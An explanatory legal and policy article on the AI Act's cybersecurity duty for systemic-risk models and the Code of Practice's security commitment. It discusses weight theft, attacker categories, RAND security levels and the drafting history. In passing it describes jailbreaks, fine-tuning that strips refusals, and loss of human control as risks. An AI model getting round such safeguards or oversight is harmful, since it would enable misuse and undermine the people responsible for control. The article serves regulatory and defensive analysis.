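# Security mitigations required by the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

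## The AI Act's cybersecurity duty and the Code of Practice

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models on which companies build chatbots, coding assistants and other products. Article 55, in that chapter, requires providers of the most capable models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for those models. A provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The Act states this duty in one sentence. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 describes how a company can meet it. Its Safety and Security chapter ("the Code" below) sets out which attackers a provider should plan for and what its defences should achieve.

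### Model weights

A trained AI model is a set of computer files. The files hold the model's weights, which the Code calls parameters. In a large model, these are many billions of numbers that training has adjusted step by step until the output became useful. Anyone with the files and enough suitable chips can run the model without the developer's servers or permission. Producing the weights takes a great deal of time on expensive hardware, but copying them takes no longer than copying any other large file.

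Many leading developers therefore sell access to their models but keep the weights private. A customer sends a request over the internet, the model runs on machines the provider controls, and the customer gets back only the answer. Weights count as unreleased if the provider has not put them up for public download, even if millions of people use the model every day.

Much of a provider's control over misuse depends on the provider running the model itself. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) gives examples of safety mitigations, and several work only under that condition: filtering inputs and outputs, admitting only vetted users, and widening access in stages. They do not restrict a thief who runs a copy elsewhere. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is somewhat more robust to theft, since the refusal behavior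 is stored in the weights and copied with them. But anyone who has the weights can train them further, which can weaken or remove the refusals. The chapter lists such "fine-tuning attacks" among the pressures that safety mitigations have to withstand.

The provider also cannot take back a stolen copy. If a model is found to pose unacceptable risk, a provider that follows the Code may have to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Those steps work on a service that the provider runs, or on customers who have a contract with it. Someone holding a stolen file has no such contract, and can copy the file and pass it on. The drafters' list of possible sources of systemic risk includes model theft, the removal of guardrails and weak infrastructure security. Good security does not prevent paying customers from misusing a model, but many of the safeguards against that misuse stop working once the weights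 are stolen.

### Which models the duty covers

The duty applies only to a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" (a systemic-risk model, for short). Article 3 defines the three concepts behind this term. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into many different products. High-impact capabilities equal or surpass those shown by the most advanced general-purpose models. Systemic risk is a risk that is specific to such capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale along the chain of companies and users who depend on the model. The impact may come from the model's reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to interests such as public health, public security or fundamental rights.

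Samwald and colleagues make this more concrete with four risks that every company following the Code has to examine:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Article 51 places a model in the class if technical evaluation shows that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because such evaluation is open to dispute, Article 51(2) adds a measure that is easier to count: a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on numbers in the form that computers use for fractions). A chip performing 10^15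 of these operations per second would take about 317 years to reach that threshold, which is why developers train on many thousands of chips at once. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the high-impact condition, or of learning that it will, so notice may be due before training ends.

Under Article 52(2), a provider may try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission, by arguing that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission rejects the argument if the evidence is insufficient. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if the model performs like a larger one.

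The definition of high-impact capabilities changes as the most advanced models improve, but the training-compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations stays fixed until the Commission amends it. A model that led the field at release therefore stays above the threshold even after newer models overtake it. Article 52(5) lets a provider request reassessment only if the Commission itself designated the model. Article 52 has no express procedure for removing a model that was classified through notification. An exemption for weaker models may still relieve the provider of the Code's security requirements.

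In practice the class is narrow. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes the Safety and Security chapter as relevant only to a "small number of providers of the most advanced models". They are developers at or near the frontier, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Article 2 covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and a provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before doing so.

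### What Article 55(1)(d) requires

Article 55(1) requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. The cybersecurity duty, at point (d), requires them to give both the model and its physical infrastructure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text of the Act.

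That is the whole binding rule. It covers physical infrastructure as well as software, which on any sensible reading includes the data centres where the weights are stored. *Recital 114*, as the European Commission publishes it, expressly applies the rule both to models offered on their own and to those inside a larger product. The rule does not list controls, name an attacker or set a technical standard. The definitions in Article 3 do not cover "cybersecurity" or "adequate", and the meaning of "adequate" needs separate discussion.

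### The legal weight of the Code

The Act leaves the details of this brief duty to a code of practice. Article 56 makes the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, responsible for encouraging and facilitating codes that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The Commission appointed nine independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs for the Safety and Security chapter. The chairs were Matthias Samwald, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. The nine led the drafting for nine months, according to their own statement on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reports nearly 1,000 participants in the whole process. The code's two other chapters, on transparency and copyright, cover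 duties that apply to general-purpose models more widely.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duty in Article 55(1)(d) applies equally to providers that refuse to sign and to Signatories, meaning providers that have signed the Code and rely on it to show compliance. Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on a code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard (a technical norm that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request) is available. After that, a provider that complies with the standard is presumed to meet the obligations the standard covers. A provider that uses neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

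The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance, and the Commission promises Signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. But following the Code creates no presumption of conformity, and its opening objectives state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. In principle, the Commission could find that a Signatory that had followed every measure still fell short of Article 55(1)(d), or that a company outside the Code had met the duty by other means. The Commission does not have to measure non-signatories against the Code, but it has no obvious alternative for comparison, and a non-signatory with visibly weaker protection would probably need to explain the difference.

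In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies as signatories to the full Code of Practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter and has to prove compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way. Meta announced before the first signatures came in that it would not sign (Euronews, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, 2025). None of the large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot, is on the list.

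The number of signatories does not reliably show how many companies have taken on security commitments. The European Commission explains in its *General FAQ* that the Safety and Security chapter is optional for companies that neither develop nor intend to develop a model with systemic risk. Commitment 6 matters for the few companies with frontier models, and most of the Western ones are on the list. Other companies can still sign, since the FAQ sets no deadline.

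### Dates, and what the Digital Omnibus changed

The duties for general-purpose models, including the one on cybersecurity, have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Providers of models that were already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into line. This grace period doesn't cover systemic-risk models that first reached the EU market in 2026, and it matters less each month as customers move to newer models.

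The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, a few days before enforcement began. Its amendments skip from Article 50 to Article 56, so Article 55 and the definition of a systemic-risk model in Article 51 are unchanged. The Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it gave providers of general-purpose models no extra time.

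One amendment does bear on the Code. Article 56(6) used to let the Commission approve a code of practice by implementing act, a form of binding secondary legislation, and so give it general validity throughout the EU. The Omnibus removed that power. In recital 41 the European Union's legislators explained that codes of practice have "limited legal effect", and in particular give no presumption of conformity, so that formal approval was not strictly necessary. Providers should still be able to rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. (The recital cites Article 54(2) for this, a provision about authorised representatives; the legislators presumably meant Article 55(2).)

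The Commission has therefore lost one way to extend the Code to companies that never signed it. Under Article 56(9), it could still set its own common rules for the duties in Article 55 if the AI Office judged the Code inadequate.

### How Commitment 6 is laid out

Security is the sixth of the Code's ten commitments and consists of two measures and an appendix. Under Measure 6.1, a Signatory defines a Security Goal, which states which threat actors its defences are intended to stop. Under Measure 6.2, it implements security mitigations that meet this goal, "including" those in Appendix 4. The Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, so a Signatory has to do more than Appendix 4 requires if its Security Goal demands it. The appendix has five parts: general security of networks and devices (4.1), protection of unreleased weights (4.2), hardening of the interfaces through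 which software and staff reach those weights (4.3), insider threats (4.4), and assurance that the defences work (4.5). These parts contain 25 mitigation objectives, each with at least one listed measure for achieving it. For example, the first objective in Appendix 4.2 is accountability over every stored copy of the weights, and the listed measure is a secure internal registry of all devices and locations that hold one. A Signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The one exemption is for a model less capable than at least one model whose weights are already publicly downloadable. For any other model, the commitment ends when the provider publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them.

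## What counts as adequate protection

Article 55(1)(d) requires "adequate" protection, but the Act does not define the word. Commitment 6 of the Code, drafted by Samwald and colleagues, addresses this by requiring a Signatory's security to keep the systemic risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft" acceptable. Commitment 4 sets out how a provider decides what is acceptable.

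Whether protection is adequate depends on what could happen if it failed. The same locks and encryption may be enough for a model whose theft would only embarrass its developer, but far too weak for one that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen. They can also become inadequate if further training makes the model more capable. Financial loss doesn't count on its own. If thieves copied a model that had cost a billion euros to train but gave nobody a new way of doing large-scale harm, the risk in the sense of Commitment 6 might well be acceptable.

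Under the Code's recitals, Signatories are to interpret every commitment in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and the glossary ties the word "appropriate" to the same purpose. On that basis, the requirements listed in Measures 6.1 and 6.2 are means to an acceptable level of risk, and a provider that meets all of them can still fall short. A Signatory could argue that adequate protection is only what those Measures list, since Commitment 6 refers to protection "as specified in the Measures for this Commitment", but the recitals count against this narrower reading.

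### How a provider decides that a risk is acceptable

Commitment 4 applies the same test to theft as to any other source of systemic risk. The provider identifies the risks and writes scenarios of how each could occur. For example, a criminal group might copy the weights, retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and use it to find software flaws for ransomware attacks. The provider then estimates the probability and severity of the harm and compares the result with criteria in its Framework, the standing document on how it assesses and reduces systemic risk.

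Those criteria must include risk tiers for the four risks that every Signatory must examine. A tier is a measurable level defined mainly by what the model can do, such as giving a non-expert substantial help with a known biological weapon. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. The Framework also outlines the safety and security mitigations each tier would require, so the provider has to think about stronger security before it has a model that needs it.

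The provider must also build in a safety margin to allow for capability gains after the assessment, tests that missed some of the model's capabilities, and mitigations that attackers get around or switch off. Incomplete testing matters a lot in the case of theft, because a thief can spend months retraining the model and connecting it to better tools, while the provider's evaluators may have had only a few weeks. The provider also cannot rely much on the model's refusals, because the Code's definition of a model includes versions with few or no safety mitigations, and a thief may take one of those.

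Under Measure 4.2, a Signatory may go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or it can foresee that they soon won't be, it has to restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add mitigations and assess the risks again. Some of these steps do more against misuse than against theft. Withdrawing a model from sale reduces the number of servers that hold it, but the weights still exist and are still worth stealing. Improving security, deleting the weights, or stopping before training produces a more dangerous model would each do more to prevent theft. The bar on further development is therefore probably more important for preventing theft than the bar on sales.

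Each provider writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the Code gives no figure, so two companies with identical models could reach different answers. This is the weakest part of the definition, since the company that judges the risk also profits from going ahead. However, the company must justify its criteria, and the AI Office receives the Framework without redactions. Appendix 4 also sets a minimum that applies whatever the provider's criteria. For example, a Signatory could not skip encryption just because it considered the theft of its model harmless, unless the exemption for weaker models applied.

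### Recital 115 and assets other than weights

The Act explains the duty in *Recital 115*. Recitals help courts interpret a law but impose no duties. This one lists dangers that cybersecurity protection "should duly consider" and assets whose protection could help. Most of these dangers and assets have a counterpart in the Code.

| Item in recital 115 | Where the Code deals with it |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, model theft | Commitment 6 names all three |
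| Accidental model leakage | The glossary counts it as an insider threat, which the Security Goal must cover |
| Cyberattacks | Appendix 4.1 (general network security) and Appendix 4.5 (detection and response) |
| Circumvention of safety measures | Commitment 5, on safety mitigations |
| Model weights | Appendices 4.2 and 4.3, and part of 4.4 |
| Servers | Limits on physical access in Appendix 4.2, network security in Appendix 4.1 |
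| Data sets | One objective in Appendix 4.4, with checks of training data for tampering |
| Algorithms | No objective of their own |

The Code is stricter than the recital in one respect, because the recital calls for protection along the entire model lifecycle "if appropriate" and Commitment 6 omits that qualification.

The Code covers data sets and algorithms in much less detail than weights. Checking training data for tampering protects the model from sabotage, but no objective in Appendix 4 specifically concerns someone copying the data. The gap is wider for algorithms, and stolen training methods can be very valuable. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the American research organisation RAND, examines how developers could protect the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. It reports that better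 algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a given performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, someone who stole two years of unpublished improvements could match the original developer's performance with an eighth of the computing power they would otherwise need.

It is doubtful that Article 55(1)(d) covers such a theft. The article protects the model and its physical infrastructure, and a training method is neither. The recital mentions algorithms only among the things whose protection "could" help to secure the model. Commitment 6 is about risks stemming from the Signatory's own models, but when a rival trains a new model with a stolen method, the risk stems from the rival's model. Two points favour coverage, however. The glossary's definition of exfiltrating weights extends to "associated assets of a model", which it leaves open and which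 might include training code stored alongside the weights, and Appendix 4 is only a minimum.

The duty is probably best read as covering methods and code only as far as their theft endangers the model itself. An intruder who copies the software that runs the model may find in it a way to reach the weights, so a provider has to protect that software. The Code does not protect what a researcher who joins a competitor remembers about how the last training run recovered from a failure. The theft of an ordinary training-code repository falls between these cases. The network controls in Appendix 4.1 would make that theft harder, though that is not their purpose.

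The RAND study also suggests how much a duty to protect methods would add. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 routes by which insights can leak, and the experts they consulted rated human routes, such as spying and careless conversation, as highly feasible for attackers of every skill level. They mainly recommend compartmentalisation, so that few people know the whole of a method. This would be added to weight security, which already protects methods in part because the weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them. Appendix 4.4, by contrast, ties background checks to access to the weights or to the systems that control that access, so a researcher who knows every training method but cannot reach the weights needs no check under that measure. At the strictest levels in the RAND framework, developers would restrict researchers' travel and communication, a requirement that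 would be hard to derive from the single word "algorithms" in a recital.

### Jailbreaks and the rule for high-risk systems

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Someone with an ordinary account can write one without breaking into any system. Recital 115 places the circumvention of safety measures under cybersecurity, but the Code covers it in Commitment 5, which requires safety mitigations to be sufficiently robust against jailbreaks and against retraining that removes refusals. Commitments 5 and 6 use the same test of acceptable risk, but the classification still matters because only Commitment 6 exempts weaker models and ends its duty at open release. A provider that publishes its weights no longer has to protect them, but it must still keep the risk of misuse acceptable.

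The two commitments are usually easy to separate by asking whether the attacker exceeded the access the provider allowed. An intruder who breaks into the provider's systems and switches off an output filter gets the same answers as a successful jailbreaker, but the intruder's access is unauthorised, so Commitment 6 applies. A stolen customer login is harder to classify, for example when a criminal uses a vetted laboratory's account to reach a less restricted version of the model. Both commitments seem to apply, because the Code lists vetting users as an example of a safety mitigation and using someone else's account is unauthorised access. Appendix 4 offers little help, since its access controls mainly concern the provider's own network and the model weights.

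Article 15 of the Act contains a different cybersecurity rule for high-risk AI systems, which are those with sensitive uses such as recruitment or credit scoring. Standard Intelligence, in a compliance guide, summarises the rule as resilience against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. The main concern is that the system keeps working properly for the people it affects. For example, a bank's credit-scoring tool has an Article 15 problem if an applicant finds a way of wording a form that always produces a high score, even if the model's weights are secure. Theft of the weights may not engage Article 15, because the tool would go on producing the same scores.

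*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) analyses Articles 15 and 55 separately. The articles overlap when an attacker tampers with training data, which can both distort a system's outputs and sabotage the underlying model. A company that builds a high-risk system on its own systemic-risk model must satisfy both articles, and complying with one does not establish compliance with the other.

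### Whether meeting Appendix 4 is enough

A Signatory that has put every measure in Appendix 4 in place might argue as follows:

1. Article 55(1)(d) requires adequate cybersecurity protection.
2. Article 55(2) lets a provider rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance.
3. The Commission and the AI Board have found this Code adequate for that purpose.
4. Appendix 4 contains what the Code requires on security.
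5. A provider that implements Appendix 4 therefore complies with Article 55(1)(d).

According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, the finding on the Code of 1 August 2025 expressly covered the cybersecurity mitigations under Article 55(1)(d). The security measures listed in Appendix 4 are only a minimum. A Signatory that expects a foreign intelligence service to try to steal its model weights needs further measures if the listed ones would not stop it.

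Even if a Signatory can show that it has fulfilled all of Commitment 6, its protection may not count as adequate under the Act, because adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Code's definition of "adequate" doesn't bind the courts either. The European Commission acknowledges in its FAQ that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Court could read "adequate" more strictly or more loosely than the Code does.

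Adherence to the Code still has considerable value as evidence. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) promises to focus its enforcement for adhering providers on monitoring their adherence. It may also treat commitments that a provider has carried out as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine, which can reach 3% of global annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office was also prepared to regard Signatories that had not yet implemented all their commitments as acting in good faith.

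In practice, a provider that keeps Commitment 6 would rarely breach the Act, because the Code defines adequate protection by its result. If a new attack makes a listed measure useless and a Signatory still relies on it, the Signatory's protection may no longer be adequate under Article 55(1)(d), but its risks are probably no longer acceptable under Commitment 6 either. The Code and the Act are more likely to diverge where the Commission considers a provider's own acceptance criteria too lax, or where a court reads recital 115 as covering assets that Appendix 4 leaves out. Whether a theft has occurred does not settle whether protection was adequate, since acceptable risk is more than zero and a provider with inadequate protection may have been lucky.

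### What a provider that has not signed must show

A company that stays outside the Code, as Meta said it would, must still show that it complies with the Act. According to Section 5.1 of the guidelines, it must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they ensure compliance, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the Code. It may also receive more requests for information, and for access to evaluate its models, throughout the models' lifecycle. The European Commission's stated reason is that the AI Office will know less about how such a company complies.

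The Code is still not formally the standard for every company, because the guidelines are not binding and give the gap analysis only as an example. But a company that does this analysis has to go through the Code's measures and account for any it lacks, which is much of the work a Signatory does when it replaces a listed measure. Soon after the Safety and Security chapter was published, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, described it as a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations worldwide.

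Signatories can already replace one control with another that achieves the same objective, so staying outside the Code brings less technical freedom than it might seem to. A non-signatory can also dispute the objectives themselves, the Code's definition of the outside attacker, or the way the Code tests for acceptable risk. It might argue, for example, that strict limits on how much data can leave its data centres make some controls on individual devices unnecessary.

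A company that doesn't sign the Code also gives up some protection. The exemption for weaker models is in the Code but not in Article 55, so a non-signatory with an older model would have to persuade the Commission that light security is adequate for it. A non-signatory that implemented all of Appendix 4 could use this as evidence of adequate protection, but it is less clear whether the company could claim the reduction in fines, which depends on commitments under a code.

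## Outside attackers the Security Goal must cover

No defence stops every attacker, so a provider has to decide which ones to plan for. Measure 6.1 of the Code requires a Signatory to record that decision in a Security Goal, which specifies "the threat actors that their security mitigations are intended to protect against". Every goal must cover at least "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". In choosing them, the Signatory must consider at least its models' current and expected capabilities.

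Measure 6.2 requires defences that meet the Security Goal, so if a company leaves foreign intelligence services out of its goal, the measure does not require it to defend against them. The Code separately defines insiders, meaning people and AI models that already have access.

### The attacker in the glossary

The glossary defines a non-state external threat as a hostile operation by non-state actors roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals. They spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation, and start with "major pre-existing cyberattack infrastructure but no pre-existing access to the target organisation".

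"Several months" has no fixed length. If it means six, EUR 1 million split among ten people comes to about EUR 16,700 per person per month. If it means three, the figure is about EUR 33,300. Either amount pays a skilled professional well but leaves little for expensive purchases. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study of how attackers might steal AI models, uses $500,000 as an illustrative price for a way to run code on someone's machine through the Chrome browser. Buying one would use roughly half the budget and, over six months, leave a little over EUR 8,000 per person per month.

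But the EUR 1 million covers only this operation. Under the definition, the group already has infrastructure such as servers, malware and a few unpublished software flaws, and reusing it costs nothing extra. The group's total resources may therefore be far larger than this budget. A ransomware gang earning tens of millions a year would still fit the definition if it assigned ten people to attack one AI company for half a year.

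The condition about access applies only at the start of the operation. A month later, the attackers may have tricked or bribed an employee into giving up a password. The experts RAND consulted put the chance of success at more than 80% for deceiving staff and 60 to 80% for bribery when attackers of this class target an average technology company with basic security. Success here means getting closer to the weights, not necessarily stealing them. The estimates are also for whichever member of the class is best placed to try, who may be an insider. Still, a provider can't treat outsiders and insiders as separate problems, since a competent outsider will try to recruit or impersonate an insider.

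The definition also describes a single operation, while a leading developer faces many. If its defences stop 95% of operations of this size and 20 groups try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. The glossary does not specify a number of attempts, but Commitment 6 requires the resulting risk to be acceptable, and that risk depends on how often attackers try.

The glossary doesn't define "non-state", which is probably the hardest word in the definition to apply. For example, ten hackers at a private firm might work under contract for an intelligence service. If they use only their own tools, the defences that would stop a criminal gang should stop them too, so excluding them because of who pays them makes little sense. If the service also gives them intercepted communications and a stock of unknown software flaws, they are no longer comparable to ten professionals,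 and the provider should plan for them as a state attacker.

### RAND's five attackers and five security levels

The Code's drafters took this definition almost word for word from RAND (2024). For that study, RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and identified 38 ways attackers could reach a model's weights. They sorted attackers into five categories by what their operations can do, and defined a security level (SL) for each as the protection needed to stop attackers in that category.

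| Category | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Level needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups, standard operation | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
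| OC5 | The most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. An OC4 operation has 1,200 person-months and about $8,300 for each, which is less per person-month than a six-month OC3 operation has. The OC4 attacker is more dangerous because it has more specialists, with more varied skills, and state resources such as legal cover and access to communications networks.

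The Code's outside attacker matches RAND's OC3 category, except that the amounts are in euros instead of dollars. RAND includes insiders in OC3 because defending against them takes a comparable investment, while the Code lists them separately. Together, the two attackers that every Security Goal must name are therefore very close to OC3. One difference is that RAND classifies attackers by capacity and uses labels such as "cybercrime syndicates" only as examples, so OC3 also includes small, low-budget state operations. Under the Code, these operations don't count as non-state threats.

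The level that corresponds to this attacker is SL3, which RAND describes as a system that "can likely thwart" such operations. Its researchers also drew up a benchmark for each level, a list of measures that they estimate to be the minimum. The SL3 benchmark includes everything in SL1 and SL2 and adds, among other things:

- storing weights centrally, on devices used for nothing else;
- letting authorised users work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult;
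- two independent layers of security, so that one failure does not expose the weights;
- suppliers whose security matches the company's own;
- continuing penetration tests and attacks by an elite external team that has access to designs and code.

RAND reasons that a defender at this level has to assume the attacker has some unexpected advantage, perhaps an unknown software flaw or more time spent studying the system than its developers had. Removing ways into the system is therefore more useful than searching for each individual fault.

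Appendix 4 of the Code overlaps with this benchmark and also includes confidential computing (hardware that protects data even while a program is using it), which RAND places at SL4. But it doesn't require two independent layers or set an objective for suppliers' security. A Signatory could therefore carry out every listed measure and still lose its weights to ten professionals, for example if one stolen administrator password bypassed all its controls. That Signatory would have to add defences to meet its Security Goal.

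RAND's benchmarks don't determine what a Signatory must do either. The researchers offer them as information for security teams, not as a compliance regime, and the experts disagreed about the details. Some wanted SL3 to require slightly more, and others slightly less. They disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

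### How the drafts changed

RAND's level was once part of the commitment. The first draft of the Code dealt with safety and security in a single measure, and respondents asked for something more concrete. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in December 2024, gave security its own commitment. Signatories would have had to thwart theft by "highly motivated and well-resourced non-state actors", including insiders, "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark". The chairs said they had specified a level they believed appropriate in response to these requests and expected feedback on it.

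That draft, however, only "encouraged" Signatories to adopt SL4 or higher, and to advance research on such measures, if they expected "state-level adversaries" to attempt theft.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) kept SL3 as the minimum. A sample framework by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, showed how a company might follow the draft and called for mitigations that met at least the RAND SL3 security goal. The second draft had used the word "benchmark", which invites a check against RAND's list. The word "goal" gives a company more freedom to choose how it stops OC3 attackers.

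No commitment in the final text of July 2025 includes a RAND level. Each Signatory defines its own goal, and the glossary defines the minimum attacker that the goal must cover. The text still cites RAND's study, but only in Measure 7.3, as an example of guidance that a Signatory can use in its Model Report to explain how its defences meet the goal.

The chairs did not explain this change when the Code came out. Their statement, which accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, refers to "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" in the drafting as a whole. One plausible reason is that a numbered level from an outside document fits poorly with the third draft's drafting principles, which warn against unnecessary proxy metrics and favour recognising alternative approaches that achieve equal or better results. RAND itself had also warned against using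 its levels as a standard. Another plausible reason is that a fixed reference would have tied the Code to a document that the EU does not control.

The change affects the required minimum less than it appears to, because SL3 means security that can probably stop an OC3 attacker, and every Signatory must now plan for attackers who match OC3. However, the Code no longer provides a ready-made list of measures. Under the second draft, the AI Office could have asked a company why it lacked a particular SL3 measure. Now it has to ask whether the company's defences would stop the attacker, which is more relevant but much harder to judge from documents.

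The second draft protected "unreleased algorithmic insights" alongside weights, but Appendix 4 of the final text does not mention the insights. This omission weakens the argument that Commitment 6 covers the theft of training methods as such.

### Whether the goal must cover states

For a frontier developer, a Security Goal that covers only criminal gangs and insiders is hard to reconcile with Measure 6.1, even though the measure doesn't mention states. The goal has to include "other expected threat actors", and those words aren't optional because the Code uses "including" to introduce a minimum. The developer also has to consider what its models can do. A model that substantially helps with cyberattacks or weapons development is worth stealing for an intelligence service, and several services have the means to try.

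The Code's purpose favours reading "expected" as what a careful provider in the same position would expect. If the word meant only what the provider itself expects, a provider could avoid the requirement by not looking into which attackers to expect.

The evidence suggests that such a provider would expect states to try to attack it. RAND estimates that the leading cyber nations can each carry out more than 100 operations a year at the OC4 scale. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they know of never became public, so a lack of public reports is weak evidence that no attacks occurred. There are also few targets, since the chairs assumed when drafting the chapter that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk models.

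The drafting history can support either side. The second draft encouraged Signatories to protect against states they expected to attack, and the final text uses a similar condition but requires the goal to cover expected attackers. But the drafters removed the phrase for state attackers. If they had wanted to require companies to defend against intelligence services, they could have kept it and changed "encouraged" to "commit". A court could reasonably give weight to that, although the general wording is broad enough to include states without naming them.

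The main practical objection to requiring defenses against state-level attackers is that they would be expensive and slow down work. SL4 calls for four independent layers of security, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and checks on investors. RAND expects such measures to require much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than SL3. The experts disagreed most about these measures, so a company could spend heavily and slow its researchers down without knowing how much its security had improved. The burden would be heaviest for the smallest Signatories.

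RAND (2024) judged it infeasible to protect models that interact with the internet against the most capable attackers (SL5), and estimated that developing and deploying the missing security measures might take about five years. SL5 would probably also require help from the national security community, because governments run counter-intelligence services, can expel foreign agents, and know about attacks that companies never hear of. It seems odd to make a private firm responsible for defeating an adversary that regularly penetrates government agencies.

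These objections are strongest against a duty to stop OC5 operations and weaker against a duty to plan for standard state operations, which are much more common and which better security can make much harder. A goal that lists "state actors" without further detail does not distinguish between the two. A provider could instead commit to stopping most standard state operations and acknowledge that a top-priority operation by a leading power would probably succeed.

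Commitment 4 would still apply after that acknowledgement. The analysis should still cover such an attacker, and if theft by that attacker would create an unacceptable risk, the fact that nobody can prevent it is a reason not to develop the model further. A provider would probably argue that top-priority operations are rare, or that the theft would add little to what the thief already has. The second argument is good for a model only slightly ahead of those that anyone can download, but weak for a model with a dangerous ability that no open model has.

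The Code requires a Signatory to defend against states only if it ought to expect them as attackers, which today applies to at least the developers of the strongest unreleased models. A company whose model is only slightly stronger than the best open models can reasonably argue for stopping at the defined minimum, but it would need to reconsider before training a stronger successor. A provider can rely partly on government help to meet its Security Goal, but needing that help does not excuse it from setting one.

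The Security Goal may also need to cover the provider's own government. RAND mostly assumes secret theft by a foreign state, but warns that companies will find security much harder in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets. A secret intrusion by a domestic agency is unauthorised access, so the goal should include it if the company should expect it. Commitment 6 concerns unauthorised access, so it probably does not cover a company handing over the weights under a valid legal order.

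### Who gets to read the goal

The Signatory describes its Security Goal and security measures in the Model Report and explains how the measures meet the goal. The AI Office can compare these reports and notice, for example, that only one of two companies with similar models plans to defend against foreign intelligence services.

The public may learn much less, because Measure 10.2 requires a Signatory to publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only if and insofar as this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The Signatory may also remove details that would weaken its security or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary of a Model Report must include a high-level description of the security mitigations, but the Measure does not expressly require it to name the attackers.

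Companies have little reason to keep the category of attacker they plan for secret, though they have good reason to hide the layout of their security systems. A thief learns little from knowing that a company plans for OC3 or OC4, but outsiders need that information to judge whether the plan suits the model. RAND designed its categories partly for this purpose. In 2024, its researchers observed that companies' voluntary safety policies often defined their levels by the attackers a model should be secured against, but had not yet set out concrete plans for security measures.

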